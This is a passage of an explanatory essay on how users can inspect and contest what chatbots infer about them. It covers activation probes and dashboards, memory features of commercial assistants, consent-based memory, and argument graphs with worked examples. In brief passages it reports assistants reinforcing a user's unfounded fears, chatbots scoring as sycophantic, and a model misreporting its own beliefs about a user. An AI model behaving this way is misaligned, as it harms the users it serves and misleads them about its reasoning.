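A study of nineteen people can reveal problems but can't measure how common they are. With three attributes per person, there were at most 57 readings after the sixth turn. Even if these were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 78% would run from about 67% to 89%. The comparison between men and women is weaker, because one of the two groups had at most nine members. The 78% also leaves out socioeconomic status, the attribute behind the Hawaii answer. The volunteers were highly educated and the panel was new to them, so their reactions are a poor guide to whether people with little schooling would understand it, or whether anyone would still look at it after a month.

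### A model of the user or a model of words

In a talk, Viégas (2024) herself questioned what the method's probe detects. Her example was the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", from which the probe predicts a wealthy user. The network may have inferred that the user is wealthy, which she called a world model, or the probe may have merely picked up that "Rolls-Royce" is a word associated with wealth, which she called a word model. If the probe only detects words, the dashboard may show a belief that the chatbot never acts on, and a user who tried to correct it would be wasting their time.

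Garg tested how well users' words alone could identify these attributes by training ordinary text classifiers on the same conversations. These classifiers count words and short runs of letters and have no access to LLaMa2Chat's activations. They identified age with 98% accuracy, gender with 92%, education with 97% and status with 96%. Every reading probe came within two percentage points of these figures, and every control probe was slightly less accurate than the classifiers.

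Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the available room it fills:

*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict. For gender, the rounded figures put the probe (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or a quarter, of the way from floor to ceiling. That fraction means almost nothing because the gap is so small. Garg's re-examination of probes for truth offers stronger evidence. A text classifier trained on comparisons between numbers scored 49% on judging Spanish–English translations, no better than chance. Probes trained on the same comparisons scored 97%, closing 94% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

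TalkTuner's data could not provide such a test, because the language models generated lines meant to reveal the attribute. Text classifiers trained on GPT-3.5's conversations fell to 76% accuracy for gender and 88% for age when tested on LLaMa2Chat's, so some of the clues they had learned reflected how GPT-3.5 writes rather than anything about the user. Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish that the network models its user nor rule it out. That seems right, so a figure like 97% should not reassure anyone about the dashboard.

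Better evidence comes from changing the activations and watching the replies. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied causal mediation analysis to several open models, splitting the influence of a user's attributes on a reply into two steps. They first measured how attributes in the input changed the probe's reading, and deleted single words to trace their effects. Then they edited the activations directly and measured how the replies changed. Across 120 requests, editing the activations had the same causal effects as stating the attribute in the conversation. They concluded that the user model helps cause the replies in every model they tested.

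A classifier that only counts words could not produce this result, since nothing it learns can alter a reply. Without further training, the probes also identified the self-reported gender of Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy, so they had learned more than GPT-3.5's style. Steering shows that a push in the "wealthy" direction is enough to change the recommendations, much as typing "I am wealthy" would be, but it doesn't show that the network relies on that direction when a user merely mentions her car. Establishing this would require removing the direction and checking whether the owner of the Rolls-Royce still gets the expensive suggestions.

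On balance, the dashboard's pins are more trustworthy than its bars, because a user can see whether pinning a category changes the reply. But when a bar shows "low status: 86%", she has to trust that the figure describes something the chatbot acts on.

### Asking the chatbot instead

A dashboard can be useful even though the traveller could ask the chatbot, "What do you assume about my finances?" The model can generate a fluent answer without drawing on whatever shaped its flight recommendations.

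An informal experiment from 2025, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, compared the two methods on Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model. Probes read the user's age group from the model's activations with up to 95% accuracy. When asked to name the age group at the end of each of 600 conversations, the model overwhelmingly answered "child". To check that it wasn't just favouring that word, the experimenter gave each age group a random six-letter code and asked for that instead. Accuracy was again low and was highest for children. Steering the activations towards the correct group improved both kinds of answer.

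The experiment used synthetic conversations like TalkTuner's, so Garg's objection applies here too. A probe trained on the correct labels may have learned to detect words about dinosaurs or retirement, which would not prove that the model had inferred anyone's age and then failed to report it. Either way, an adult who asked would have been told that the model classed her as a child, even though its other answers might have suited an adult.

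Larger models also do poorly at inferring users' characteristics from real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tested whether Kimi K2.6, a frontier reasoning model, could infer them from the topics users had discussed. The model did better than a rule of always naming the most common group for gender, but worse for age, education and marital status. For education, it scored 33 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100, while the rule scored 60. The conversations may have contained too few clues. But the topics still shift the advice, so a user who asked for a description of herself could get a wrong one and not notice that influence.

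Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce instead trained decoders, which are networks that turn another model's activations into statements about its user. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, they report that the decoders did better than direct questioning and also worked in new contexts. The decoders also predicted how the model would behave after targeted edits to its internals, which is a harder test than matching a label. One case that motivated the work is an assistant that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears, which the user would struggle to discover by asking.

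*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related Transluce system that learns to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. A conversational decoder could suit lay people better than four bars, because they could ask about savings or visas as well as the categories a developer chose in advance. But a decoder may also describe a belief that the model's computation doesn't support. Developers can at least check its statements against the model's later behaviour.

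People without access to a chatbot's activations can test its behaviour. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) includes questions whose answers reveal an inference, such as whether the user can afford to buy a house. The traveller could open two fresh chats and ask for the same flight in both, mentioning in only one that she is between contracts. If the direct flight is missing only from that chat, she has grounds for complaint that don't depend on what the chatbot says about itself. She would need to repeat the comparison a few times, since replies vary by chance.

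### Newer readouts, built and imagined

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have developed readouts for lay people that show the chatbot's traits rather than the user's. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. About half then saw a wheel-shaped chart, computed from the model's activations, of how empathetic, sycophantic or toxic their chatbot was likely to be. When participants predicted their chatbot's traits from their own instructions, they misjudged 11 of the 15 that the researchers could analyse. For example, they expected their chatbots to be more empathetic and honest, and less sycophantic, than the activations indicated.

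Participants rated the chart 6 out of 7 for helpfulness on average, but it changed very little. Those who saw it tried no more versions of their instructions than the others did, ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards (5.6 out of 7, against 5.1), which seems unearned. The chart may not have raised trust at all, though, because the change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ significantly between the groups.

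A later version did better. For Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, the chart tracked six traits and moved with the conversation. The researchers computed a direction *v* for each trait by subtracting the model's average activations when it showed the opposite trait from those when it showed the trait. With *a* as the activations at the end of the user's latest message, the score is:

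*s* = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

The interface can display this before the reply appears. In a randomised study with 246 people, those who saw a chart were better at predicting and judging the chatbot's behaviour than those who saw none, by about a third of a standard deviation. The moving chart beat a fixed one by a similar margin, and the charts also reduced people's overconfidence in their predictions. This is much stronger evidence than TalkTuner's that lay people can learn something useful from a network's internals. The study did not test whether they could dispute what they saw, and the chart had no pins.

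Huang, Yeh and colleagues list 11 interfaces to networks' internals in their survey. Only TalkTuner and the two charts serve lay users, and of these three, only TalkTuner lets people see what the network encodes about them or change anything. The researchers also imagine a successor called Latent Mirror, which they did not build or test. In their scenario, a user notices that her assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and short walks. Latent Mirror searches her past conversations and the model's internal features, and proposes that the assistant has inferred that she has a chronic illness. It shows her the passage that led to the inference, in which she mentioned a symptom in passing. She can suppress the inference and compare the assistant's suggestions before and after.

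The important addition is the passage behind the inference, because a user who sees it can respond, for instance by explaining that the symptom was her father's. TalkTuner showed users a percentage without the evidence for it, so they could only overrule it. Kay wanted user models to show their evidence in 2001, when they were records that a programmer could read. This is far harder with a neural network, because the software has to find the right feature among a great many and show that it caused the suggestions. The scenario assumes that both steps work.

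### Access and exposure

Each of these tools requires access to the model's activations. The Media Lab team used an open model that it could run itself, but a user of a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT cannot attach a probe to it. The provider could do so and show users their readings without publishing the model. Participants in the 2025 Harvard workshop that Weaver describes called for giving users access to the traits that models infer about them, and for incentives for companies to open their models. Commercial interests may discourage companies from doing either. Weaver cites an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in which a car dealer's sales chatbot confidently estimates how much a customer is ready to spend. The dealer would have little reason to show her that estimate, and even less to let her lower it.

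Making a profile readable also makes it easier to misuse. An estimate of someone's income is hard to misuse while it is scattered across thousands of activations. Once a provider displays it as a labelled bar, a partner can read it over the user's shoulder, an advertiser can buy it and a court can demand it. Workshop participants worried that malicious actors could weaponise dashboards. Huang, Yeh and colleagues warn of targeted advertising and tailored persuasion, and want such interfaces to respect people's rights to see, correct and erase what a system holds about them.

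These dangers remain when the profile is hidden, because a provider can run the same probes without telling anyone. But displaying the profile makes the information easier for other people to access. A provider could reduce that risk by computing the readings only when a user asks for them and deleting them when she closes the panel. It would also have to leave out some attributes, since a bar showing health or sexuality could do more harm on a shared screen than a wrong guess does inside the network.

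## Correcting stored memories and written inferences

An assistant with memory keeps notes about its user in ordinary text, which is much easier to contest than numbers inside a neural network. The traveller can read a sentence such as "User is short of money" and delete it. Whether it stays deleted depends on how the assistant writes and uses its notes.

Suppose that in March, months before her trip to Lisbon, she asked the booking assistant for the cheapest dormitory beds in Porto because a friend was going there. A typical memory system would process that chat in four steps:

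1. **Extraction.** A language model picks out facts about the user, such as "User asked for dormitory beds under €25."
2. **Inference.** It combines these with other facts and draws a conclusion she never stated: "User is short of money."
3. **Storage.** The system saves one or both sentences as text, outside the network.
4. **Retrieval.** When she asks about flights to Lisbon, the system looks for stored text relevant to her message and adds it to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model then replies much as if she had just said that she was short of money.

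Before the first step, she can use a temporary chat, which the assistant doesn't save to memory. Once the sentences are stored, she can edit or delete them, or switch memory off to stop the assistant from retrieving them.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses "memory" for extracted facts and "inference" for conclusions that go beyond them. Commercial assistants mix the two. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. In 2024 ChatGPT wrote notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. Since 2025 a background process has also drawn on past chats, and the 2026 version synthesises its memory from many conversations at once. For example, it can turn a note about a planned trip to Singapore into a note about a past one once the dates have passed. This keeps notes current,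 but the process may also rewrite a note after the user has reviewed or corrected it.

### What the main assistants let users see

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has the most complete list of memories. It saves them as separate topics during a chat, and the settings page shows everything it remembers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can open, edit or delete each topic. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive information about matters such as health or religion, and it never stores a few other kinds, such as immigration status, even on request.

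ChatGPT shows a summary that users can correct by highlighting a passage or typing in a box. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026, warns that the summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for it. ChatGPT may also list sources, such as a past chat or an email, below a personalised reply, but this list may be incomplete too.

Gemini keeps an editable list of things users have asked it to save. A label under a reply usually shows when Gemini has used this list, though Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* cautions that the label is sometimes wrong. Gemini can also learn from past chats and, for some subscribers who opt in, from Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history. Users cannot directly delete a conclusion Gemini has drawn this way. In its help page from March 2026, Google tells them to delete chats and disconnect apps instead.

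A demonstration by OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell a memory from an inference. ChatGPT plans a few free days in Singapore for a user who, OpenAI explains, likes wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners. It ranks the city's hawker centres, large halls of food stalls, last among its suggestions because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating". The user may have said this once, or ChatGPT may have inferred it from her preference for quiet dinners. If she loves hawker food, she would need to know which happened to decide whether to correct something she said or object to ChatGPT's reasoning.

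### Why a deleted conclusion can come back

If the traveller deletes "User is short of money", the March chat about hostels stays in her history, and the background process may well write the same sentence the next time it reads that chat. If she deletes the chat instead, the sentence may remain. OpenAI therefore tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to remove the information from archived chats, files and connected apps. It also warns that turning memory off and later on again may create new memories from old chats.

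Deletion can also be incomplete on the other assistants. Deleting a Claude chat used to remove it from the memory built from past chats. In the newer version Anthropic describes, memories remain after the chats that produced them are deleted, and users have to delete them separately. Google explains that information may remain in a past chat if a user only disconnects an app, or in the app if they only delete the chats.

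Deletion also fails for a simpler reason, which is that it doesn't tell the assistant what was wrong. The traveller has several more precise options:

| What she does | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a fact | She removes the hostel chat and every note made from it. | She loses the hostel names, which her friend may ask for again. |
| Corrects a fact | "The hostels were for a friend." | The assistant may still think she is short of money because she is between contracts. |
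| Disputes an inference | "I am between contracts, but I have savings." | The assistant may draw the same conclusion again unless it keeps her answer with the fact. |
| Limits where it applies | "Use my work situation for job searches and never for travel." | The false belief may still affect advice about salaries. |

She should probably correct the fact about the hostels first, because other conclusions, such as that she likes dormitories, may depend on it. But she also needs to dispute the inference, because she really is between contracts, and that supports it too.

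Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives an example of a wrong inference from accurate data. Gemini sees hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and assumes he loves golf, but he is there because he loves his son. Deleting the photos would make no sense. Google suggests telling Gemini "I don't like golf", which would correct the belief but wouldn't tell Gemini why he goes. "I go to watch my son play" would be better, because Gemini could then still suggest golf clubs for the son's birthday.

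An inference can also be true but applied too widely. MediaPost reports that Google uses the term "tunnel vision" for relying too heavily on one personal inference, as might happen when someone who loves coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia. The inference is correct, so this person would only want to limit where it applies. One way to do this is to keep separate memories, as Claude does for each project. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is less suited to this. OpenAI says it reduces future references to the information without deleting the source. If ChatGPT stopped mentioning the traveller's finances but still chose slow flights, she would be worse off, because she would lose the sign that something was wrong.

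A correction lasts only if it reaches the process that writes the memories. The assistant could store "User has savings; the hostels were for a friend" and check it whenever it rereads the old chat. Anthropic promises that edits to a topic apply to every later conversation. OpenAI lets users correct the summary but does not explain whether a correction always survives the next synthesis.

### Which inferences people accept

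Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to export their chat histories. A research tool called the Reflective Layer extracted facts from each person's messages, drew inferences from those facts, and linked each inference to the messages it was based on. Each participant rated about 12 inferences. They picked half because those stood out to them, and the tool picked the other half, which it had scored as the most sensitive. Participants gave 215 ratings in total, then sketched in interviews who should have access to what.

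Participants were mostly curious rather than upset. Their average comfort was 4 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They rated 77% of the inferences accurate. About 10% of all inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and another 7% were accurate but uncomfortable. For example, one participant disliked seeing an inference about legal records and gender identity in the current political climate.

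Inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising scored an average of 1.7 for comfort, compared with 3.2 for those they found intrusive but unsurprising. These averages cover only 23 and 12 inferences respectively, but a statistical model of all the ratings also linked surprise to discomfort separately from intrusiveness. Showing people the messages behind an inference might therefore make some of them more comfortable with it, as well as better able to dispute it.

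Several complaints resembled the traveller's. One person pasted in a job description, and the tool treated it as a fact about them. When another brainstormed for a course, it inferred an interest in acting. It also drew conclusions from messages that someone else had typed on a shared account. One participant, whose single request the tool had taken for a habit, wanted to reply, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." Her objection was that the evidence was too thin, which can be fair even when the inference is true.

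Participants' comfort with an inference also depended on who would use it. It averaged 3.8 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside tools that act on a person's behalf. Monteiro and colleagues recommend letting users correct or withdraw a false inference, restrict an accurate one, and set an expiry date for one that matters only for a while. An expiry date would suit the belief that the traveller is between contracts, which will become false when she finds work.

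The study is more useful for the kinds of objection it found than for how common they are. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, and half were included because they looked sensitive, so the percentages don't measure how often ChatGPT itself gets people wrong. The participants were also very familiar with AI, and people unwilling to hand over their chat history could not take part.

### What people think a memory is

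People can only correct a memory if they know it exists. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27 and mostly students, with ChatGPT's memory as the main example. Some thought memory lasted only as long as one chat window. Others thought their chats went into the model's training data. Still others thought the model summarised what they wrote and kept the important points, which is roughly how saved memories work. Many admitted they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

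These beliefs affect what people would do about an error. Someone who thinks a new chat wipes the memory has no reason to look for a list of saved notes, and someone who thinks the information has gone into the training data may see no point in deleting it. One participant knew he could delete a memory but doubted that the company would remove it from its database. His doubt was partly justified, since OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

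Participants wanted to know what the assistant had inferred, how confident it was, and which memories it had used in a reply. One suggested a warning icon that would appear when a new memory was about to replace an old one. Participants also complained of inaccurate memories, but these complaints are weaker evidence about stored notes because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, participants confused different kinds of memory. One man's coding assistant, for example, kept returning to his first instruction until he started afresh, which sounds like a problem within a single conversation.

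### A memory that needs the user's consent

Relic, the system Verì designed to govern the memory of a companion chatbot called Gumi, avoids many of these problems by storing only what the user has confirmed. If a user says she is moving too fast and barely slept, Gumi may ask whether to remember those words and bring them up tomorrow. If she agrees, Relic saves them with their source, an expiry date, a count of how often Gumi has recalled them, and whether Gumi may raise them again.

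The user's corrections take priority. If Gumi describes her as "accelerated" and she replies that she was just happy, her wording replaces Gumi's in later conversations. She can also tell Gumi to forget a memory, or pause a group of memories without deleting them. Under these rules, the traveller's assistant could have saved "looking for hostels for a friend" with the traveller's permission, but it could not have added "short of money" unless she agreed.

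But Relic does draw some conclusions without asking. For example, it can flag that a user seems to be growing dependent on Gumi. Researchers can see this flag, but Gumi receives only an instruction, such as to send fewer messages, and the user sees nothing. Verì hides the flags from users partly so that nobody presents them as a diagnosis. However, if Relic flagged a user wrongly, she would find Gumi more distant and have no explanation to contest. The planned inspection screen would also leave out these flags.

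There is little evidence that Relic works for users. Verì and one other person each used Gumi for about a month in the summer of 2026. Neither asked to correct or forget a memory, and the pilot did not deliberately test those functions. Verì also ran 180 invented scenarios, but with scripted responses instead of a live model. By Verì's checklist, Relic has met three of the seven requirements for making broader claims. The pilot and the scenarios show that parts of the design can run, but not whether people would find the constant confirmations worthwhile.

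### Reviewing in advance or answering when it matters

The main objection to memory pages is that few people will make the effort to read them. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it, and few students in the Tutor3 trial checked how the system had adapted their course. Neither case measures how many people review their memories on today's assistants, but people have little reason to visit a page of notes that mostly seem harmless.

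Zhang and colleagues suggest that new memories should require the user's approval, and that an assistant should treat its important inferences as hypotheses for the user to confirm. Approving every memory would be tedious. Gumi's other participant answered only three of 14 check-in prompts, although these were questions about the user rather than requests to approve a memory. Monteiro and colleagues warn that asking permission for every action could become too great a burden.

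A more promising approach is for the assistant to check an inference with the user just before acting on it. Before hiding the direct flight, the assistant could say, "I'm leaving out more expensive flights because you looked for hostels in March. Is money tight?" The traveller would see the mistake at once and have a reason to answer.

The assistant still has to decide which inferences deserve a question. Let *p* be the probability that the inference is wrong, *L* the loss to the user if the assistant acts on it anyway, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. It should ask when:

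*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose there is a 30% chance that she isn't short of money, that missing the direct flight would then cost her the equivalent of €60, and that being asked a question would annoy her as much as losing €1. The expected loss from not asking is 0.3 × €60 = €18, so the assistant should ask. If the same belief only affects which of two cafés the assistant lists first, and a mistake would cost her €2, the expected loss is €0.60, so it shouldn't ask.

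One weakness is that the assistant has to estimate *p* itself. If it is overconfident and puts the chance of error at 1%, the expected loss on the flight also falls to €0.60, and the assistant never asks. It also cannot ask about an influence that nobody has traced, such as the effect of past chat topics on a model's salary advice. And a user in a hurry may click "yes" without reading, making it appear that she confirmed the guess.

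Google's Gemini lets users check without relying on the assistant's confidence. They can choose "Try without personalization" to regenerate a reply. If the direct flight appears only in the second version, the traveller has good reason to suspect her profile. But she won't know which belief was responsible, and she would have to think of checking.

Questions at the moment of use should handle most errors that affect a decision, because they take little effort and come when the user cares about the answer. They work much less well after a large change in someone's life. Google admits that Gemini may struggle with events such as divorces. A newly divorced user would not want to explain the divorce again each time she books a table or a hotel, and would find it easier to spend an hour correcting the memory page.

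## Challenging a conclusion through its arguments

When the traveller says that the hostels were for a friend, she removes one reason to think she needs the cheapest route to Lisbon. The assistant then has to work out how strongly the remaining reasons support that conclusion. If a language model does this, nobody can see how it weighs the correction. An argument graph makes the weighing explicit. It contains a claim, arguments for and against the claim, and sometimes arguments for and against those arguments, each with a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed rule computes the claim's strength from the strengths of the arguments, so a user who changes an argument can see how the claim's strength changes.

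Researchers in computational argumentation have worked on such methods for over three decades. According to *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026), practical use often stalled because people had to prepare the knowledge and rules for each subject by hand. Language models can now write the arguments from ordinary text.

### From arguments to a score

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced a method for judging whether a claim is true. It has three steps:

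1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. It can then do the same for each of those two arguments, which makes a graph of seven boxes including the claim.
2. The model gives each argument a base score, which is its strength before anyone counts the arguments for and against it. The claim gets a base score too, either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate.
3. A rule called DF-QuAD computes the final strengths, starting with the arguments furthest from the claim. If the claim ends above 0.5, the system labels it true.

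DF-QuAD first combines the arguments on each side. If the arguments on one side have strengths *v*₁ to *vₙ*, their combined strength is:

*F* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁) × (1 − *v*₂) × … × (1 − *vₙ*)

A side with no arguments has a combined strength of 0. Two supporters at 0.8 and 0.5 have a combined strength of 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so extra arguments help, but by less and less. Now let *v*₀ be the base score of the claim, *vₛ* the combined strength of its supporters and *vₐ* that of its attackers. The final strength is:

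- *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀) × (*vₛ* − *vₐ*) if the supporters are stronger
- *v*₀ − *v*₀ × (*vₐ* − *vₛ*) if the attackers are stronger
- *v*₀ if the two sides are equal

Suppose the assistant considers the claim "She needs the cheapest route" about a user and gives it a starting score of 0.5. She asked about hostels, which supports the claim with a strength of 0.8, but she also said time matters, which attacks it with a strength of 0.6. Support exceeds attack by 0.2, so the claim's score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, and the assistant accepts it.

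The traveller then adds "The hostel was for a friend" as an attack on the supporting argument, with a base score of 0.7. The supporting argument falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24. The attacks on the claim now outweigh its support by 0.36. The claim therefore falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.32, and the assistant drops it.

| | Base score | Strength before she objects | Strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
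| Claim: she needs the cheapest route | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| For: she asked about hostels | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Against: she said time matters | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Against the hostel argument: it was for a friend | 0.7 | not yet in the graph | 0.70 |

A chatbot could also list its reasons in prose, which is called chain of thought when the model writes them before answering. But those reasons may not be what produced the answer, so refuting one may not change the answer. With the graph, the rule uses only the arguments and their scores.

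The main argument for computational argumentation is that it makes systems contestable. Leofante and colleagues hold that a contestable system needs an explanation, grounds from the person contesting, a way for the two to interact, and a means of redress. They object that common explanations, such as counterfactuals, don't let a person follow up. With an argument graph, the traveller reads the explanation, supplies her grounds as a new argument, and gets redress when the rule recalculates the conclusion.

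### Putting the graph on a screen

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public website that uses the method. A user types a claim into a chat, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030". The arguments appear beside the chat as boxes, joined by green lines for support and red lines for attack. She can move a slider to change an argument's base score, or press a button to add an argument for or against any box. She can write her objection in the chat, and the app can turn it into an argument and attach it in the right place. If she trusts a particular document, she can upload it as a PDF for the model to draw on.

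The chat is probably the best of these for a lay user, since the traveller would naturally type that the hostel was for a friend. The rest of the app suits specialists better. A user has to enter a key that gives the app paid access to an OpenAI model, and the settings offer three calculation rules. The developers allow only two layers of arguments to avoid overloading people, but each box can have up to four arguments on each side, which would put 8 arguments in the first layer and 64 in the second.

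The app also handles only yes-or-no questions, so the traveller could ask it whether she needs the cheapest route but not to choose among five routes.

Dejl and colleagues report no test with users, and Freedman's group had only planned one. Vasileiou and colleagues list what researchers would need to learn from such tests, including how easily people can find and correct a mistake, and whether checking the arguments takes longer than doing the work unaided. The answers probably depend on the subject. If the claim were about a drug interaction, the traveller might have no idea whether to give an argument 0.7 or 0.2.

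### The more accurate version is harder to contest

Freedman and colleagues did test accuracy, using three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. They adapted the claims from questions about common misconceptions, questions that need strategic reasoning, and medical exams. The table gives the percentage of claims that two OpenAI models judged correctly with one layer of arguments.

| Model and claims | Direct question | Chain of thought | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, claim starts at the model's estimate |
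|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, strategic reasoning | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

These models are now old, so the differences between methods matter more than the percentages. If the claim starts at the model's own estimate, accuracy stays within three points of what a direct question achieves. If it starts at a neutral 0.5, accuracy is 4 to 12 points lower than with a direct question. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's initial estimate, which is not explained by any argument in the graph.

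That opinion also makes the claim harder to contest. Suppose the model had started "She needs the cheapest route" at 0.9 instead of 0.5. With the same arguments, the claim would have stood at 0.92 before the traveller's objection and 0.58 after it. She would have refuted the main argument against her and still got the slow route. She could then dispute only the starting score, which has no reasons attached. For beliefs about a user, a neutral start is probably worth some loss of accuracy, because she can supply facts that the model lacks.

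### Faithful to the graph, whatever is in it

DF-QuAD always gives the same result for the same graph, so the graph faithfully shows how the system reached its score. It doesn't show why the model generated those arguments or base scores. Freedman's group ran the models with some randomness allowed, so the traveller could ask twice and get different arguments. Leofante and colleagues want explanations to be robust, meaning that two people with similar cases should not receive drastically different ones, but DF-QuAD doesn't guarantee this.

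An illustration in the paper shows how odd a base score can be. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model's argument against begins "Without access to precise historical records", which sounds more like an admission of ignorance than a reason to disbelieve the claim. It still received 0.70. The wording of the instructions matters a great deal too. In a pilot with 200 claims about misconceptions, the accuracy of one model, Mixtral, ranged from 56% to 77% depending on which prompts the researchers used to generate and score the arguments. (The claims started at 0.5 in these runs.)

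The traveller would not have needed to object if one score had been modestly different. If the model had given the hostel argument 0.55 instead of 0.8, the claim's score would have been 0.475.

The choice of rule can also settle the outcome. Freedman and colleagues tried an alternative called the quadratic energy model, which was slightly less accurate. It subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters' total to get *E*, and then moves the base score towards 1 or 0 by this fraction of the remaining distance:

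*h* = *E*² / (1 + *E*²)

If the traveller's objection had a base score of 0.5 instead of 0.7, the claim's score would fall to 0.40 under DF-QuAD and she would win, but under the quadratic rule it would be 0.501 and she would lose. Both rules are reasonable, and a lay person can choose between them only by checking which one gives the answer she wants.

Freedman and colleagues prove that if a user strengthens or adds an argument on one side of a DF-QuAD graph, the claim's strength cannot move towards the other side. However, it might not move at all. If a second supporting argument, that the traveller typed the word "cheapest", had a strength of 1, the supporters' combined strength would be 1 whatever happened to the hostel argument. The claim would stay at 0.70 even after she explained about her friend. The quadratic rule guarantees some movement, which may be a better reason to choose it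 than accuracy, because a user who makes a good argument and sees nothing change will probably conclude that the controls are broken.

### Winning without a better reason

The person contesting can also be arbitrary. In an example from Freedman's group, a user notices fallacious reasoning in the argument against a true claim and lowers that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which correctly changes the system's answer from false to true. But the same change in score would have had the same effect if the argument had been sound, because the reason for a change doesn't affect DF-QuAD's calculation.

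The traveller could have won without mentioning her friend. If she raises "she said time matters" from 0.6 to 1, the claim falls to 0.40. Repeating the point also works. If she adds "I'm in a hurry" at 0.6, the two attackers have a combined strength of 0.84, which exceeds the hostel argument's 0.8, and the claim falls to 0.48. The formula counts the repetition as a new argument, so the model could cause the same error by writing two versions of one argument.

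How much it matters that users can inflate scores depends on who is harmed by a false conclusion. If the traveller exaggerates her wish to arrive early, she pays for a more expensive flight herself, so the assistant might as well let her. An applicant for a loan or a benefit has a reason to inflate every score in her favour, so an agency could not let her set them.

Leaving all the scores to the model would create the opposite problem. The criteria in the prompt include both whether an argument is accurate and whether it makes a "compelling case", so a short remark such as "it was for a friend" might score lower than a polished paragraph, even though it settles the matter.

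The assistant could instead automatically give a high score to her statement about her friend, and score her claim about the transit visa only after checking the rules.

It would also help to show how much the outcome depends on a score. In the running example, her objection succeeds at any base score above 0.25, because that is enough to bring the hostel argument below 0.6. The assistant therefore only has to treat her as somewhat believable, and scores of 0.7 and 0.9 lead to the same result.

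### Working backwards from the answer

Some formal work starts from the result a user wants and searches for a change that produces it. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, study graphs in which every link also has a weight between 0 and 1. An argument's strength is multiplied by the weight of its link before it counts for or against another argument. The weight expresses how relevant the argument is, separately from the base score, which expresses how far someone believes it. Weights would let the traveller say that she did search for hostels for herself, but that her choice of where to sleep has little to do with how she chooses flights. The ordinary graph cannot express this properly.

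Yin and colleagues define the contestability problem as finding weights that give the claim a chosen strength. They prove which strengths are possible in graphs without loops. The claim is strongest when every supporting link has weight 1 and every attacking link has weight 0. It is weakest when the links from its attackers have weight 1, the links from its supporters have weight 0, and the attackers themselves are as strong as possible. For rules such as DF-QuAD, every value in between is also possible. In the traveller's original graph, the claim's strength could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. If she wanted 0.1, she would need a new argument because no set of weights would produce that strength.

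To find suitable weights, their method measures how much the claim's strength changes when each weight changes slightly:

sensitivity of a link = change in the claim's strength / change in the link's weight

It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that brings the claim closer to the target, and repeats. For the traveller, the sensitivity is 0.4 for the hostel link and −0.3 for the link from "she said time matters". Suppose both weights start at 1 and she wants the claim at 0.4. The second weight is already at its maximum, so the method lowers only the hostel weight, and the claim reaches 0.4 when that weight is 0.5. The claim therefore meets her target if the hostel search is half as relevant as the assistant assumed.

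The researchers tested this on randomly generated graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 graphs of each size. The method reached the target every time, usually at the first attempt, and took under 1.5 seconds on average. The targets were always halfway between the lowest and highest possible strengths, so the test did not cover targets near the limits, which are more difficult to reach. The arguments in these graphs were also just numbers, with no content.

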